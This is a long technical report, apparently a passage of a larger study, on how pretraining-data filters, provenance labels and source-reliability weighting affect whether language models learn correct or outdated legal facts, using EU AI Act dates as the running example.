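Developers can work out a filter's effect on a claim from three numbers. Let f be the false share before filtering, pF the pass rate of documents that state the claim wrongly, and pT the pass rate of documents that state it correctly. Out of N documents, f·N are false, and f·pF·N of these pass. The other (1 − f)·N are correct, and (1 − f)·pT·N of these pass. The false share after filtering is therefore

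f′ = f·pF / (f·pF + (1 − f)·pT)

The same result is easier to use as a ratio of false documents to correct ones:

f′ / (1 − f′) = f / (1 − f) × pF / pT

The filter multiplies the ratio of false to true statements by pF / pT, where pF and pT are the fractions of false and true statements that pass. If these pass rates are equal, the false share stays the same, whether both are 10% or 90%.

A quality filter can raise the share of false documents even if it treats accurate and mistaken commentary alike. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 documents about one claim, 200 are copies of statutes, 500 are accurate commentaries and 300 are false commentaries. If the filter passes only 20% of the statutes because of their format, but 60% of all commentary, the false share rises from 30% to about 35%.

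| Documents | Before filtering | Pass rate | After filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statutes | 200 | 20% | 40 |
| Accurate commentary | 500 | 60% | 300 |
| False commentary | 300 | 60% | 180 |
| False share | 30% | | 34.6% |

The filter passes 340 of the 700 correct documents (48.6%), compared with 60% of the false ones. It removes 120 false documents but also 360 correct ones.

The next table keeps the same 1,000 documents and changes the pass rates.

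| Statutes | Accurate commentary | False commentary | False share after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 60% | 30.0% |
| 20% | 60% | 60% | 34.6% |
| 20% | 60% | 58% | 33.9% |
| 20% | 60% | 48.6% | 30.0% |
| 20% | 60% | 30% | 20.9% |

The third row uses the two-point gap from the news experiment, which barely helps. To make up for the lost statutes, the filter would have to cut the pass rate of false commentary to 48.6%. The false share falls substantially only in the last row, where the filter rejects false commentary much more often than accurate commentary.

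The invented case probably has too many statutes, because deduplication removes most copies of an official text. Suppose only five of the 1,000 documents were official, with 695 accurate commentaries and 300 false ones. Filtering out those five would raise the false share only from 30% to about 30.15%, but it might remove the only authoritative text on the subject.

### How would official text actually score?

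The 20% and 60% pass rates are assumptions, but some evidence suggests that such a gap is plausible. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) examined a classifier built like DCLM's and found that it gave many well-formed, informative pages scores of almost zero. The researchers suspect that it had learned to treat text that isn't in question-and-answer form, such as news articles, as low quality. A statute is even less like a forum answer than a news article is, while a law firm's FAQ has the format that the classifier learned to favor.

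Researchers could replace the assumptions with measurements with little effort. Hojel and colleagues have published 23.6 billion web documents, labelled by subject and type and scored with the DCLM classifier. Researchers could use web addresses to find pages from official registers and law firms, then compare their scores. The type labels would be less useful for this. The examples for "Legal/Regulatory" are contracts and terms of service, and those for "Government/Political" are legislative proposals and press releases, so neither label clearly covers a law in force. The newest crawl in the collection is from 2024, so the collection doesn't include the text of the Omnibus.

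That comparison would show whether a classifier favors commentary over statutes. To test whether it detects errors, researchers would need pairs of legal notes that differ in only one fact, such as a date or the word "banned" in place of "presumed". If the classifier gives both notes in a pair nearly the same score, it must pass accurate and false commentary at nearly the same rate.

### Better test scores may come from leaked questions

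Developers often choose classifiers by how well the resulting models do on benchmarks. A higher score could be misleading if the classifier also lets through copies of the test questions. Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Gaperon*, a project to build open French and English models. They hid 35 questions and answers from three benchmarks among 99,965 ordinary web pages, then ranked all the documents with four classifiers.

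The DCLM classifier put every question from MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, in the top 5%. If a developer keeps only the top 5% of pages, any such question that has leaked onto the web becomes about 20 times as common in the training data. FineWeb-Edu's classifier also ranked the questions highly, though less consistently. Both results fit how the classifiers were built, because a short question with a worked answer resembles a good forum reply and a textbook page.

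There are signs of this in real training data. About 24% of MMLU's questions appeared word for word in the data for OLMo 2, an open model that used DCLM's dataset, compared with 1% in its predecessor's data. Some matches mean little because the question is generic, such as "Which of the following statements is true?" OLMo 2's 7-billion-parameter version scored 6.2 points higher on the matched questions than on the rest, but other models also did better on them, so the matched questions may be easier.

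A model's MMLU score might rise after filtering because the filtered data contains more of the benchmark's questions. Even without such leaks, the filter may have supplied more text in the style of exam answers, which would help on the benchmark but not with facts such as the date a new rule takes effect. Because MMLU includes law questions, a developer could mistake the higher score for a sign that the model knows more law.

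### Classifiers that rate correctness

Developers have tried to include accuracy in their criteria. Godey and colleagues built a classifier for their own models, using Llama 3.1 70B to grade 500,000 documents as low, medium or high quality on six criteria. The first criterion was factual reliability and the use of credible sources. Two other projects rate accuracy separately.

| Project | Labelling model | How it rates accuracy | Check on the ratings |
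|---|---|---|---|
| Gaperon | Llama 3.1 70B | As one of six criteria behind a single grade | Comparison of the small classifier's grades with Llama's |
| DataMan | GPT-4 | On a scale of 1 to 5, as one of 14 ratings | Comparison with five people's ratings of 20 documents |
| Essential-Web | Qwen2.5 32B | On five levels, from "technically flawed" to "exceptionally correct" | Comparison with the labels of two other AI models |

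Each check measures agreement between ratings. None compares the ratings with an independent record of which claims are true.

In Gaperon, the small classifier agreed with Llama's grade on about 81% of 10,000 test documents. But the labelling model combined all six criteria into one grade, so a page with excellent grammar, structure and detail can earn a high grade even if it contains an error. Unlike DCLM's classifier, Gaperon's did not rank benchmark questions especially highly. Models trained on the text it selected wrote better text, according to an AI judge, but scored below most comparable models on benchmarks. A developer who chose between the classifiers by benchmark score would therefore probably have rejected the one that takes accuracy into account.

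In *DataMan*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 rate 35,700 documents and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to copy the ratings, which it did about 80% of the time. They first compared GPT-4 with five people on ten highly rated and ten poorly rated documents, chosen to differ clearly in quality, and found over 95% agreement. Agreement on such easy cases doesn't show how GPT-4 would rate a well-written note with one wrong date. They describe their human check as subjective and hope that others will develop a more rigorous one.

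The correctness levels in Essential-Web suit science better than law. The top level refers to formal proofs and precise calculations, and the level below it requires precise definitions and a strong command of the material. A specialist lawyer's note can show that command and still misstate which companies a delay covers.

Hojel and colleagues measured agreement between AI models with a version of Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

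κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

On science documents, Qwen agreed with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about correctness 77% of the time. Chance would have produced 55% agreement, so kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only about 0.5. On a random sample of web pages, kappa for correctness was 0.52, the lowest of the 12 categories, compared with 0.88 for a page's education level. The measure is also lenient, because each model could give a page two labels and one shared label counted as agreement.

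The small model trained on Qwen's labels agreed with GPT-4o and Claude more than Qwen did, with a kappa of 0.72, but it may not be a better judge of correctness. Expected agreement on science documents also rose from 55% to 78%, possibly because the small model gave the most common labels more often.

Hojel and colleagues asked six people to label 1,150 documents, but only for subject, document type, depth of reasoning and education level. Each person agreed with the AI models more than with the other people. This is a reasonable argument for letting AI models label a page's subject or type, but it offers little support for the correctness labels, which people didn't check.

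An experiment in medicine gives a rough idea of what a correctness filter achieves. Hojel and colleagues selected medical pages that their model had labelled at least "highly correct" and that met conditions on document type and reasoning, then used them for the last part of a 2.3-billion-parameter model's training. The model scored 29.5% on MMLU's medical questions, about the same as a model that continued on general DCLM data (31.0%). When they also applied the DCLM classifier to the medical pages, the score rose to 39.2%. Leaked questions are a less likely explanation here, because they had removed text that matched the benchmark. The correctness label's own effect is unknown because it was only one of several conditions, but adding the DCLM classifier, which ignores accuracy, clearly helped more on this test than those conditions did together.

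### When the labelling model has the law wrong

A labelling model that can't consult outside sources can judge a legal claim only by what it learned in training. The GPT-4 version that produced labels for DataMan was released in January 2024, before the AI Act became law. Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 were released later that year, well before the Omnibus, so none of the three could have learned the current dates for the high-risk rules. At best they would be unable to assess a page that gives those dates, and at worst they would mark it as wrong.

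The formula shows how much this can matter. In the earlier example, 70 of 100 documents give the old date and 30 give the new one. Suppose a filter passes 60% of the documents that match the labelling model's belief and 30% of those that contradict it.

| Labelling model's belief | Old-date pages that pass | New-date pages that pass | False share after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| New date | 21 | 18 | 53.8% |
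| Old date | 42 | 9 | 82.4% |

A well-informed labelling model lowers the false share from 70% to 53.8%, but the old, incorrect date still has a majority. A misinformed model raises the share to 82.4%. If developers train the next model on the resulting text and use it as a labeller, it will probably be more confident in the old date and pass the error on again.

Agreement between several models is only a partial safeguard. Most of the assistants in the AI Act benchmark made the same mistake about "limited risk", so a panel of similar models might unanimously approve a page that repeats it.

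A small classifier would have difficulty reproducing even perfect labels. To learn that the Annex III rules start on 2 December 2027, it would need labelled pages about that date, as well as pages about thousands of other provisions. A sample of a few hundred thousand web pages contains few such examples. The classifier is more likely to learn what accurate pages tend to look like, which doesn't help it detect a mistaken page that looks the same.

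Giving the labelling model the relevant law is more promising, because dated statutes helped models a lot on the German questions. A developer could retrieve the provision that a page discusses and have a large model check the page against it.

The computing time might be manageable for legal pages alone. Hojel and colleagues needed about 90,000 GPU-hours to label 23.6 billion documents with their small model, which ran 50 times as fast as the large one. The large model would need about 4.5 million GPU-hours to label the whole collection. If 1% of the collection were pages about law, labelling only those would take about 45,000 GPU-hours, plus the time to find and process the official text. The model would also need each page's publication date to distinguish articles that were wrong when published from those that have gone out of date, and text extraction may already have removed that date.

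## Can labels showing where a text came from teach a model what to trust?

A quality classifier would give the same score to two client notes that differ only in the start date for the high-risk rules. A lawyer would check who wrote each note and when. Developers can give a model the same information by adding provenance labels to the training text. Whether this improves the model's answers about law depends on how much the labels reveal about the accuracy of a single sentence, and on whether the model learns to use them.

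### What each signal reveals

Take the sentence "The high-risk rules apply from 2 August 2026", which was right until 27 July 2026 and is now wrong.

| Signal | What a reader can learn about the sentence | What the reader still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Web address | Which site hosts it, and sometimes a year or article number | Which country's law it describes |
| Publisher | Whether an official body, a law firm or a private person is responsible for it | Whether the writer made a mistake |
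| Document type | Whether it comes from a regulation, a proposal or a client note | Whether the regulation has changed since |
| Date | Which law the writer could have known | Whether the writer checked it |
| Version | Which wording of the Act a copy reproduces | Whether a newer wording exists |
| Amendment status | Whether legislators have changed Article 113, and when | Whether a paraphrase of the article is faithful |

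None of these signals is enough to show that the sentence is out of date. A developer has to compare the page's date with the date Article 113 changed. That is easy for a copy of the article but harder for a client note that never names it.

A page can also show every sign of being a good source and still contain an error. *SourceBench* (2026), a benchmark for the web pages that AI systems cite, gives its top mark for freshness to pages dated within the past 6 to 12 months, and its top mark for ownership to sites with clear leadership and contact details. The European Parliament's research timeline would probably do well on both, although it gives the wrong date for the adoption of the Omnibus. A label for the publisher's country can also mislead about jurisdiction. It would mark Mishcon de Reya's copy of an EU article as British because the firm is based in London.

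Dates are often hard to recover. *ORQA* (2026) tried to date the sources behind 480 questions about professional knowledge using only their web addresses. Many of the sources were pages from US agencies. A year in the address dated 17.9% of the sources, and a cautious guess for the whole site dated another 27.7%. The other 54.4% remained undated.

### Web addresses before documents

*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known experiment with provenance labels in pretraining. Its method, MeCo, used the simplest signal, the name of the site each document came from. For the first 90% of training, each document began with this name, such as en.wikipedia.org. The training loss covered only the document's own tokens, so the model could use the site name to predict the text but wasn't trained to predict the name itself.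 The last 10% of training used documents without site names, because most users won't supply one.

A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7 on ten benchmarks. Ordinary training on the same amount of text gave 55.7 and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7, so MeCo used a third less data. The final phase was essential, because a model trained only on labelled documents scored 50.3 when the questions came without addresses.

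Gao and colleagues then changed the label to find out why it helped.

| Label before each document | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 55.7 |
| Site name (en.wikipedia.org) | 56.7 |
| Full address | 56.8 |
| Ending only (org) | 56.2 |
| A random string for each site | 56.7 |
| A short topic written by a language model | 56.6 |

Random strings worked as well as real names as labels, so a model can benefit from seeing which documents belong together even if it doesn't recognize a name like "Wikipedia". For law, this suggests that labelling a regulator's pages could help because the pages resemble one another, even if the label doesn't mark the regulator as an authority. Gao and colleagues offer two explanations. The model may learn to prioritize useful sources, or it may organize the text better without learning anything about quality. Only the first would help against confident misstatements,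 and their experiments don't distinguish between the two.

The wording of an address did matter when it was placed in front of a question. On a common-sense test, the model scored 54.7% with no address, 60.9% with a trivia site's address and 53.6% with the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. Invented addresses that suited each benchmark also raised the ten-test average slightly, from 56.7 to 57.2. Invented sites have no record of accuracy, so the model must have responded to the words in the name or to its likeness to real sites. A made-up site that sounds like an official register might have the same effect.

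### Finer labels and blank ones

Later experiments confirmed that web addresses can speed up training, but many of their other results conflicted. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu. With full web addresses, a model needed only 60 billion tokens to match ordinary training on 100 billion. Coarse quality scores and topic labels didn't help, and adding a quality score to the address made the result slightly worse than ordinary training. They also tried MeCo and found no gain, possibly because they used different data and test software.

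Six months later, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), a team that included two of the same researchers, found in *Beyond URLs* that the labels had been too coarse. They kept the same set-up but replaced the three-level quality score with a two-digit one, and the fixed list of topics with free-form descriptions.

| Label before each document | Average on nine benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7 |
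| Full address | 47.7 |
| Coarse quality score | 46.6 |
| Fine quality score | 47.3 |
| Coarse topic and format | 46.7 |
| Fine topic and format | 47.3 |
| The same five blank tokens on every document | 47.1 |

Training with either the fine-grained quality score or the address matched the ordinary result after 60 billion tokens, while training with the fine-grained topics took 80 billion. Combining the address with the fine-grained score brought no further gain by the end of training.

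In the last row, five new tokens that were identical on every document, and so carried no provenance, gave 40% of the improvement that the address did. The information in the labels may therefore not account for all of any gains in the other rows. The quality scores are also limited because they come from FineWeb-Edu's classifier, which does not rate accuracy.

Fan and colleagues also split the address into parts. The site name alone gave 47.2 and the rest of the address 46.9. They suggest that the site name mostly conveys format and quality, while the rest works like a short summary of the page. For a legal page, that summary might include the year or the article number.

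Whether source labels help depends on the prompt. In the first of the two studies, the address-trained model scored 47.8 against the ordinary model's 46.7 when the prompt included five worked examples, but only 46.9 against 46.7 with none. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, had already found a likely reason using artificial languages. They generated sequences of symbols from 32 combinations of grammar rules and labelled half the training sequences with the rules used to generate them. They then gave each model the start of an unlabelled sequence and checked whether the model could finish it grammatically.

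| Symbols in the prompt | Trained without labels | Trained with three of five labels | Trained with all five labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 81.0% | 7.2% | 0.0% |
| 10 | 83.4% | 88.4% | 74.0% |
| 25 | 81.6% | 87.8% | 83.0% |
| 50 | 83.4% | 85.6% | 82.4% |

Models trained with detailed labels were poor at working out the rules from a short prompt. They recovered with longer prompts, and sometimes did better than the model trained without labels. Questions about law tend to be short, and one like "When do the high-risk rules start?" doesn't indicate whether the answer should come from a 2025 client note or the current regulation.

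None of these four studies measured whether a model gets a particular fact right when its sources disagree. The artificial languages contain no facts. The benchmark averages mix science questions with tests of common sense and sentence completion. The closest test is TruthfulQA, on which MeCo scored 38.5 and ordinary training scored 35.2. Ordinary training on more data reached 37.8, so the labels probably helped in the same way extra text does.

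### Facts that change at the border

A later study did test factual answers, including answers about public bodies. Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *MAPLE*, pretrained models from scratch on English-language news, with or without a label giving each article's web address, country and continent. They then asked the models questions whose answers depend on the country, such as which agency publishes census figures. Each of 1,700 questions came in two versions that differed only in the country and continent given in the prompt. A model passed if its preference moved towards the right answer for both countries.

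| Model size | Country given only in the question | Country given in training and in the question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 6.0% | 7.8% |
| 3 billion parameters | 21.4% | 24.1% |

Labelled training helped, but by less than three percentage points. Most of the improvement came from the larger model and from naming the country in the question. Every model scored zero when the prompt named no country, because the two versions of the question were then identical.

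Mukherjee and colleagues also tried each label separately and measured how well the models predicted new articles. The web address alone gave nearly all the benefit, and country names added little. When the researchers left a continent's news out of the training text, labels did not make up for the missing articles. A developer who removes a small country's official gazette can't replace the lost information by labelling the remaining text.

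Jurisdiction is one of the six parts of a governance fact, so this result applies to law better than most. But it covers only disagreements in which both answers are right, each in its own country, as with a census question. A misstatement conflicts with the actual rule for the same place.

### Learning which source to believe

Linking a fact to its source is useful, but a developer worried about misstatements also wants the model to absorb less from sources that have often been wrong. The experiment with invented newspaper names found signs of this, and two others tested for it by making each source's reliability explicit.

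In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) gave famous people meaningless aliases, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra, and trained Pythia 2.8B, an already pretrained model, in two stages.

1. The first stage mixed definitions with questions and answers about the aliases. Each definition consisted of a tag, an alias and a name. One tag, a random string of six characters, always came before definitions that agreed with the answers. Another random string always came before definitions that contradicted them.
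2. The second stage contained only new definitions, some under each tag, for aliases the model had not met before. No questions accompanied them.

The researchers then asked the model about the new aliases without showing any tag. It answered better when the definition had appeared under the reliable tag, a small difference that held up over 20 runs. All the new definitions were correct, and the model had learned to predict both groups equally well as text, so it had evidently made more use of the definitions under the reliable tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this implicit meta-learning, because ordinary training had changed how the model learned from later text.

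However, when the researchers asked directly who an alias stood for, the model did best on definitions under a third tag it had never seen before, rather than under the reliable tag. They have no explanation, and the reliable tag did best when they combined the two stages into one. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a model can learn to discount a bad source than that it can learn to favor a good one. If the unfamiliar tag's advantage held for web pages, a model might learn more from an unknown blog than from a register with a perfect record.

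Several details make it hard to predict what would happen in pretraining. The effect first appeared at about 1 billion parameters and grew with model size, which is encouraging. But it shrank when each training step included more examples, and pretraining steps include very many. It also appeared reliably only when the name came last in the definition, so a developer who puts source labels at the end of each page might see no effect.

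*Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) used labels that look more like real provenance. The researchers invented two news outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, that gave conflicting descriptions of 60 fictitious chatbots. For 40 of the chatbots, the training text also included descriptions with no outlet named, each of which agreed with one of the two outlets. An outlet's reliability was the share of these descriptions that agreed with it. The researchers then asked GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) what the other 20 chatbots do.

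| Reliability of TechNews | Answers that matched TechNews |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

For chatbots it had no other evidence about, the model repeated the more reliable outlet's descriptions, and did so almost as consistently when that outlet was right 75% of the time as when it was always right. But the test only required repeating a description. When Berglund and colleagues tried to make the model behave like the chatbot that the more reliable outlet described, their early results were inconclusive. This limit matters for legal text because applying a rule is a different task from repeating it correctly.

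Both experiments are early, small and artificial, and little training work has followed them up. With learned trust in mind, Slocum and colleagues replaced invented institutions with famous ones in their false documents, which made no difference. This suggests that ordinary pretraining, without labels, had not taught the model to trust well-known names much more than unknown ones. They did not vary how often a source had been right, so they did not test whether a model can learn to trust a source from its track record. No published study seems to have repeated either experiment with real publishers during pretraining.

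### When the question has no label

Labels may not help the ordinary user, as a simple calculation shows. In the earlier example, 70 of the 100 documents about the high-risk rules give the old date and 30 give the new one. Suppose each document has a label showing whether it appeared before or after the law changed.

| Documents | Old date | New date | Share with the new date |
|---|---|---|---|
| From before 27 July 2026 | 65 | 2 | 3% |
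| From 27 July 2026 or later | 5 | 28 | 85% |
| All | 70 | 30 | 30% |

A model that reproduces the frequencies under each label gives the new date a probability of 85% when the question carries the later label. When the question has no label, the best prediction is the average over all the documents, 30%, the same as if the developer had never added labels. A final phase without labels, like MeCo's, trains the model towards the same 30% if it uses the same mix of documents. The developer could use only current documents in that phase, but then much of any improvement would come from the choice of documents.

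Learned trust may be more useful here, because the questions in both reliability experiments had no labels. If a model learns less from an unreliable source during training, the user doesn't have to mention sources.

A model that learns to rely on labels can also perform worse without them. In *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, Jia and Wu (2026) fine-tuned models on multiple-choice questions with a short note that marked one option as correct. When the notes were removed, models trained with notes that were always right scored 32% to 41% on mathematics questions, compared with 81% to 87% for models trained with notes that were right half the time. The loss was small or absent on common-sense and science questions.

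### When a trusted publisher is wrong

A label that is nearly always right poses a different risk, because models can learn to follow it even when it is wrong. Jia and Wu put the note "(Reward: 5)" beside the correct option throughout training, then moved it to a wrong one. Models from three families chose the wrong option in 97% to 100% of cases, although they averaged 72% to 78% correct with no note. An invented word, "Florp", worked just as well as "Reward". Telling the models to ignore the note did not help. The models followed the note more often when it had been more reliable in training. On science questions, they followed a misplaced note 5% of the time if it had been right in half of the training examples, and 95% of the time if it had always been right.

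Their labels were attached to answer options in a quiz, which is very different from a publisher's name above a web page. But Krasheninnikov and colleagues saw something similar with definitions. When definitions with the good tag were right 95% of the time, the model absorbed the wrong ones among them more than it absorbed correct definitions with the bad tag, even though other training text contradicted the wrong ones. The Parliament's research service is right about most things, so a model that had learned to trust it might accept its mistaken adoption date over an accurate blog post.

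Training a model to trust labeled text can also make it less alert to falsehoods outside the label. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* trained models to accept whatever stood inside a "facts" tag. After two rounds of objections from a user, the trained models still held to a false statement in 47% to 55% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model. For false statements in the system prompt but outside the tag, a measure of how strongly the model's internal activity marked them as false fell from 1.74 to about 0.3 after training.

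Models respond inconsistently when told how reliable a source is, so telling them may not be safer than letting them learn a fixed habit of trust. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026), Gemma followed a wrong hint in 1.3% of cases when the prompt described the source as 20% reliable and in 58.6% when it described the source as 90% reliable, while GPT-5.4's behaviour hardly changed. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) found that Gemma and Qwen models moved towards a hint even when the prompt described its source as never right.

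A single trust level per publisher is too crude. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) describes Learn2Discern, a benchmark that attributes altered answers to real news outlets with known reliability ratings. Its developers say a core limitation of such ratings is that an outlet's credibility depends on the claim. For example, a data protection authority may be reliable on its own decisions but careless about product safety law.

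A good test would catch models that simply follow labels. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), a review, proposes pairing each question with verified updates and with plausible false ones, and varying the date and source separately from how persuasive the writing is. Researchers would then count how often a model changes its answer when it should and how often it does so when it shouldn't. The proposal is for documents in a prompt, but it would work equally well for labelled training text.

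### Pages that were right when published

Trusting good publishers doesn't solve the problem of superseded pages, since many of them come from excellent sources. Dates can matter a lot here, as a reform in Vietnam shows. On 1 July 2025, the country merged its 63 provinces into 34, which made many accurate pages out of date at once. In *ViAdminShift*, Phan and Nguyen (2026) asked 67 models which province various old addresses are now in. At least 20 of the models knew about the reform, but 14 of those 20 gave only the new province in at most 11% of their answers to plain questions. When the same question began with a post-reform date, some models rose to 100%.

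These models had learned the new law but still answered from the old one, much as the calculation predicts for a question without a label. They had no special training with dates, and had apparently linked old and new names to their periods from clues in ordinary text.

The position of the date also mattered. In a follow-up with 80 addresses, Phan and Nguyen put today's date in the system prompt, the hidden instructions that come before a conversation. With step-by-step reasoning off, 10 of 12 models still gave only the old province in 68% to 100% of answers. With reasoning on and an "as of" date in the question itself, seven of eight models never gave only the old province. Chat software usually puts the date in the system prompt, where it is less effective. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) examined six models whose software adds a date there, and five of them take it from the computer's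 clock. A user who asks about the AI Act would do better to type the date into the question.

Dates also seem to work better than confidence ratings as labels on retrieved text. *Metadata, Structure, or Strategy?* (2026) reversed every confidence rating, so that the least certain passages looked the most certain, and accuracy on 3,000 questions did not change. Adding the period when each fact was valid raised scores by 0.08 with coarse dates and by 0.235 with more precise ones.

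Researchers have used dates in training, but not to handle amended law. Gao and colleagues mention a 2022 study by Dhingra and colleagues that used timestamps as training labels. *TiMoE* (2025) trains separate parts of a model on text from different periods, then answers a dated question using every part whose text is no later than that date. *DatedGPT* (2026) trains a complete model for each cut-off year from 2013 to 2024. Both designs keep later information out of answers about the past, which would help with a case that an older statute governs. But neither removes outdated law from answers about the present, so an answer to a question dated December 2026 would still draw on everything published about the AI Act in 2024 and 2025.

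The most useful label for law would probably be the period for which a statement holds. A publication date is only a rough guide to that period, because some commentators wrote about the new dates before they took effect and others will keep repeating the old ones. For primary sources, a developer could take the period from an official register that keeps dated versions of each article. The label would still be too coarse for some sentences, such as the one in the Omnibus's first recital that gives a superseded date. For commentary, someone would have to match each claim to a provision and look up that provision's history.

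No published experiment seems to have trained a model with version or amendment labels. The design that Mukherjee and colleagues used for countries would suit such an experiment well, and they suggest publication dates as a next step. Researchers could ask models trained with and without validity-period labels the same question for a date before an amendment and a date after it, then compare the answers. They should include pages that were already wrong when published, since a date label does not mark those pages as unreliable.

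## How can sources be weighted by reliability?

With source reliability weighting, the developer decides before training how far to trust each source. With provenance labels, the model has to learn this during training. The arithmetic of weighting is simple, but it's hard to find out how accurate a source is on law, where a little-known blog can be right when a famous newspaper is wrong.

### Two places to apply a weight

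A weight can change how often the training software samples a document or how much the document's loss counts in training. Developers usually give every document in a finished training set equal weight. Thakkar, Bolukbasi and colleagues questioned this practice in *Self-Influence Guided Data Reweighting for Language Model Pre-training* (2023), but their weights depend on how the model responds to a sample, not on whether its source has been accurate.

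Suppose source i supplies nᵢ tokens, the software samples each of them sᵢ times on average, and it multiplies their loss by lᵢ. The source's share of training is then

shareᵢ = nᵢ·sᵢ·lᵢ / Σⱼ nⱼ·sⱼ·lⱼ

For example, if an official register supplies 1 million tokens about a law and commentators supply 99 million, the register's share is 1%. Sampling the register five times raises its share to 4.8%, and doubling the weight on its loss as well raises it to 9.2%.

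The two kinds of weight are interchangeable in the formula, but they have different drawbacks. Repeated sampling takes extra computing time and shows the model the same wording each time. The Russian company Yandex, which developed the model *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), prefers to present the same facts in varied forms. A loss weight avoids the repetition, but a document with a tiny weight takes as much computing time as any other.

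Both kinds of weight usually apply to a whole source, including its mistakes. Let wᵢ be the combined weight sᵢ·lᵢ, and let aᵢ be the fraction of source i's text about a claim that is right. The false share after weighting is

f′ = Σ nᵢ·wᵢ·(1 − aᵢ) / Σ nᵢ·wᵢ

In a hypothetical set of 100 documents of equal length, 40 come from careful publishers that are right 90% of the time and 60 come from careless ones that are right half the time.

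| Weight on careful publishers | False share | Part of the false text that comes from careful publishers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.0% | 12% |
| 3 | 23.3% | 29% |
| 10 | 15.2% | 57% |
| Careless publishers left out | 10.0% | 100% |

Weighting reduces the share of false text a lot here, but it can't bring that share below the careful publishers' own error rate. At a weight of 10, their four mistaken documents already account for more than half of the false text the model learns from.

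### Ratings of publishers

Several organizations rate news publishers for credibility, and developers could turn the ratings into weights. Chandra, El Filali and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, combined the ratings of Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC), Ad Fontes Media (AFM) and NewsGuard (NG), after converting each to a scale from 0 to 1:

base score = 0.4 × MBFC + 0.35 × AFM + 0.25 × NG

A newspaper with ratings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 would score about 0.88, and each of its statements would start with that score. Chandra and colleagues used the scores to train a small model that rates web content, not to weight pretraining data.

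They also needed examples of unreliable text, so they damaged some articles and multiplied the base score by an estimate of how much information survived. The multiplier was 0.5 for altered numbers and 0.92 for stray punctuation. Altering the numbers in this newspaper's article lowered its score from 0.88 to 0.44. But if the newspaper itself had printed a wrong number, the score stayed at 0.88.

Coverage is a bigger problem for law. *Network Information Enhances Unreliable News Domain Detection* (2026) describes a collection that merges six databases to score 11,520 news domains. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) found 532,628 hosts (roughly, separate websites) with at least three documents each in about 0.25% of a web crawl. Even if every rated domain were among them, about 98% of these hosts would have no rating.

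Some lists mainly record bad sites. *CRED-1* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) scores 2,672 domains, all in categories such as fake, unreliable, conspiracy or satire. The scores also draw on a domain's age, its popularity, how often fact-checkers have dealt with it and whether it has security warnings. None of these signals measures whether a site describes a statute correctly, and a careful lawyer's new blog might do badly on age and popularity.

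Software can extend ratings to more sites. *CrediBench* (2025) predicts a domain's credibility from its links, its text and how both change over time. It raised accuracy on a yes-or-no version of the task from 56% to 85%. The 662,000 domains in its own labelled set are classed as misinformation, crowd-sourced, malware or phishing, so the set has no category for a law firm whose client notes contain mistakes.

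An accurate specialist blog would therefore most likely have no rating, so its weight would depend on the developer's default. With a default of 0.5, an article from the well-rated newspaper that misreads a statute would count about 1.75 times as much as a blog post that gets it right.

### Agreement between sources

Truth discovery estimates accuracy from the sources' own claims, without human raters. Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge-Based Trust*, applied it to 2.8 billion facts that Google's software had extracted from the web. The method, KBT for short, works in five steps:

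1. Extract facts in a standard form, such as "Barack Obama, nationality, USA".
2. Assume at first that every source is right 80% of the time.
3. Estimate which version of each fact is true, giving accurate sources more say.
4. Recalculate each source's accuracy as the average probability that its facts are true.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the estimates settle.

KBT also estimates how often the software misread a page, because earlier work at Google had found such mistakes to be far more common than errors on the pages themselves. Without this estimate, an accurate site could be rated unreliable because the software misread it.

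The Google team compared KBT scores with PageRank, which measures a page's importance by the links it receives, and found almost no relationship. They checked 100 sites with KBT scores above 0.9 by hand and judged 85 to be trustworthy. Only 20 of those 85 had a PageRank above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% for PageRank but in the bottom half for KBT.

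The specialist blog could therefore earn a high weight without being famous. KBT can also score a site separately for each type of fact, so a newspaper could have one score for election results and another for legal deadlines. If only the newspaper misreads a statute, other sources outvote it. But if most commentators share the misreading, the method treats it as true and lowers the blog's score for disagreeing.

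A change in the law creates the same problem on a large scale. In the earlier example, 70 pages give the old date for the high-risk rules and 30 give the new one. With a starting accuracy of 80% and only two possible dates, each page multiplies the odds for its date by 0.8 / 0.2, or 4. The old date has 40 more pages, so the method calculates the odds for that date as 4⁴⁰ (more than a trillion trillion) to 1. It then lowers the scores of the sites that had updated their pages.

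KBT is also limited because it represents each fact in only three parts. This works well for a start date, but it leaves no way to include the condition that the delay in the marking duty applies only to systems already on the market.

### Comparison with primary sources

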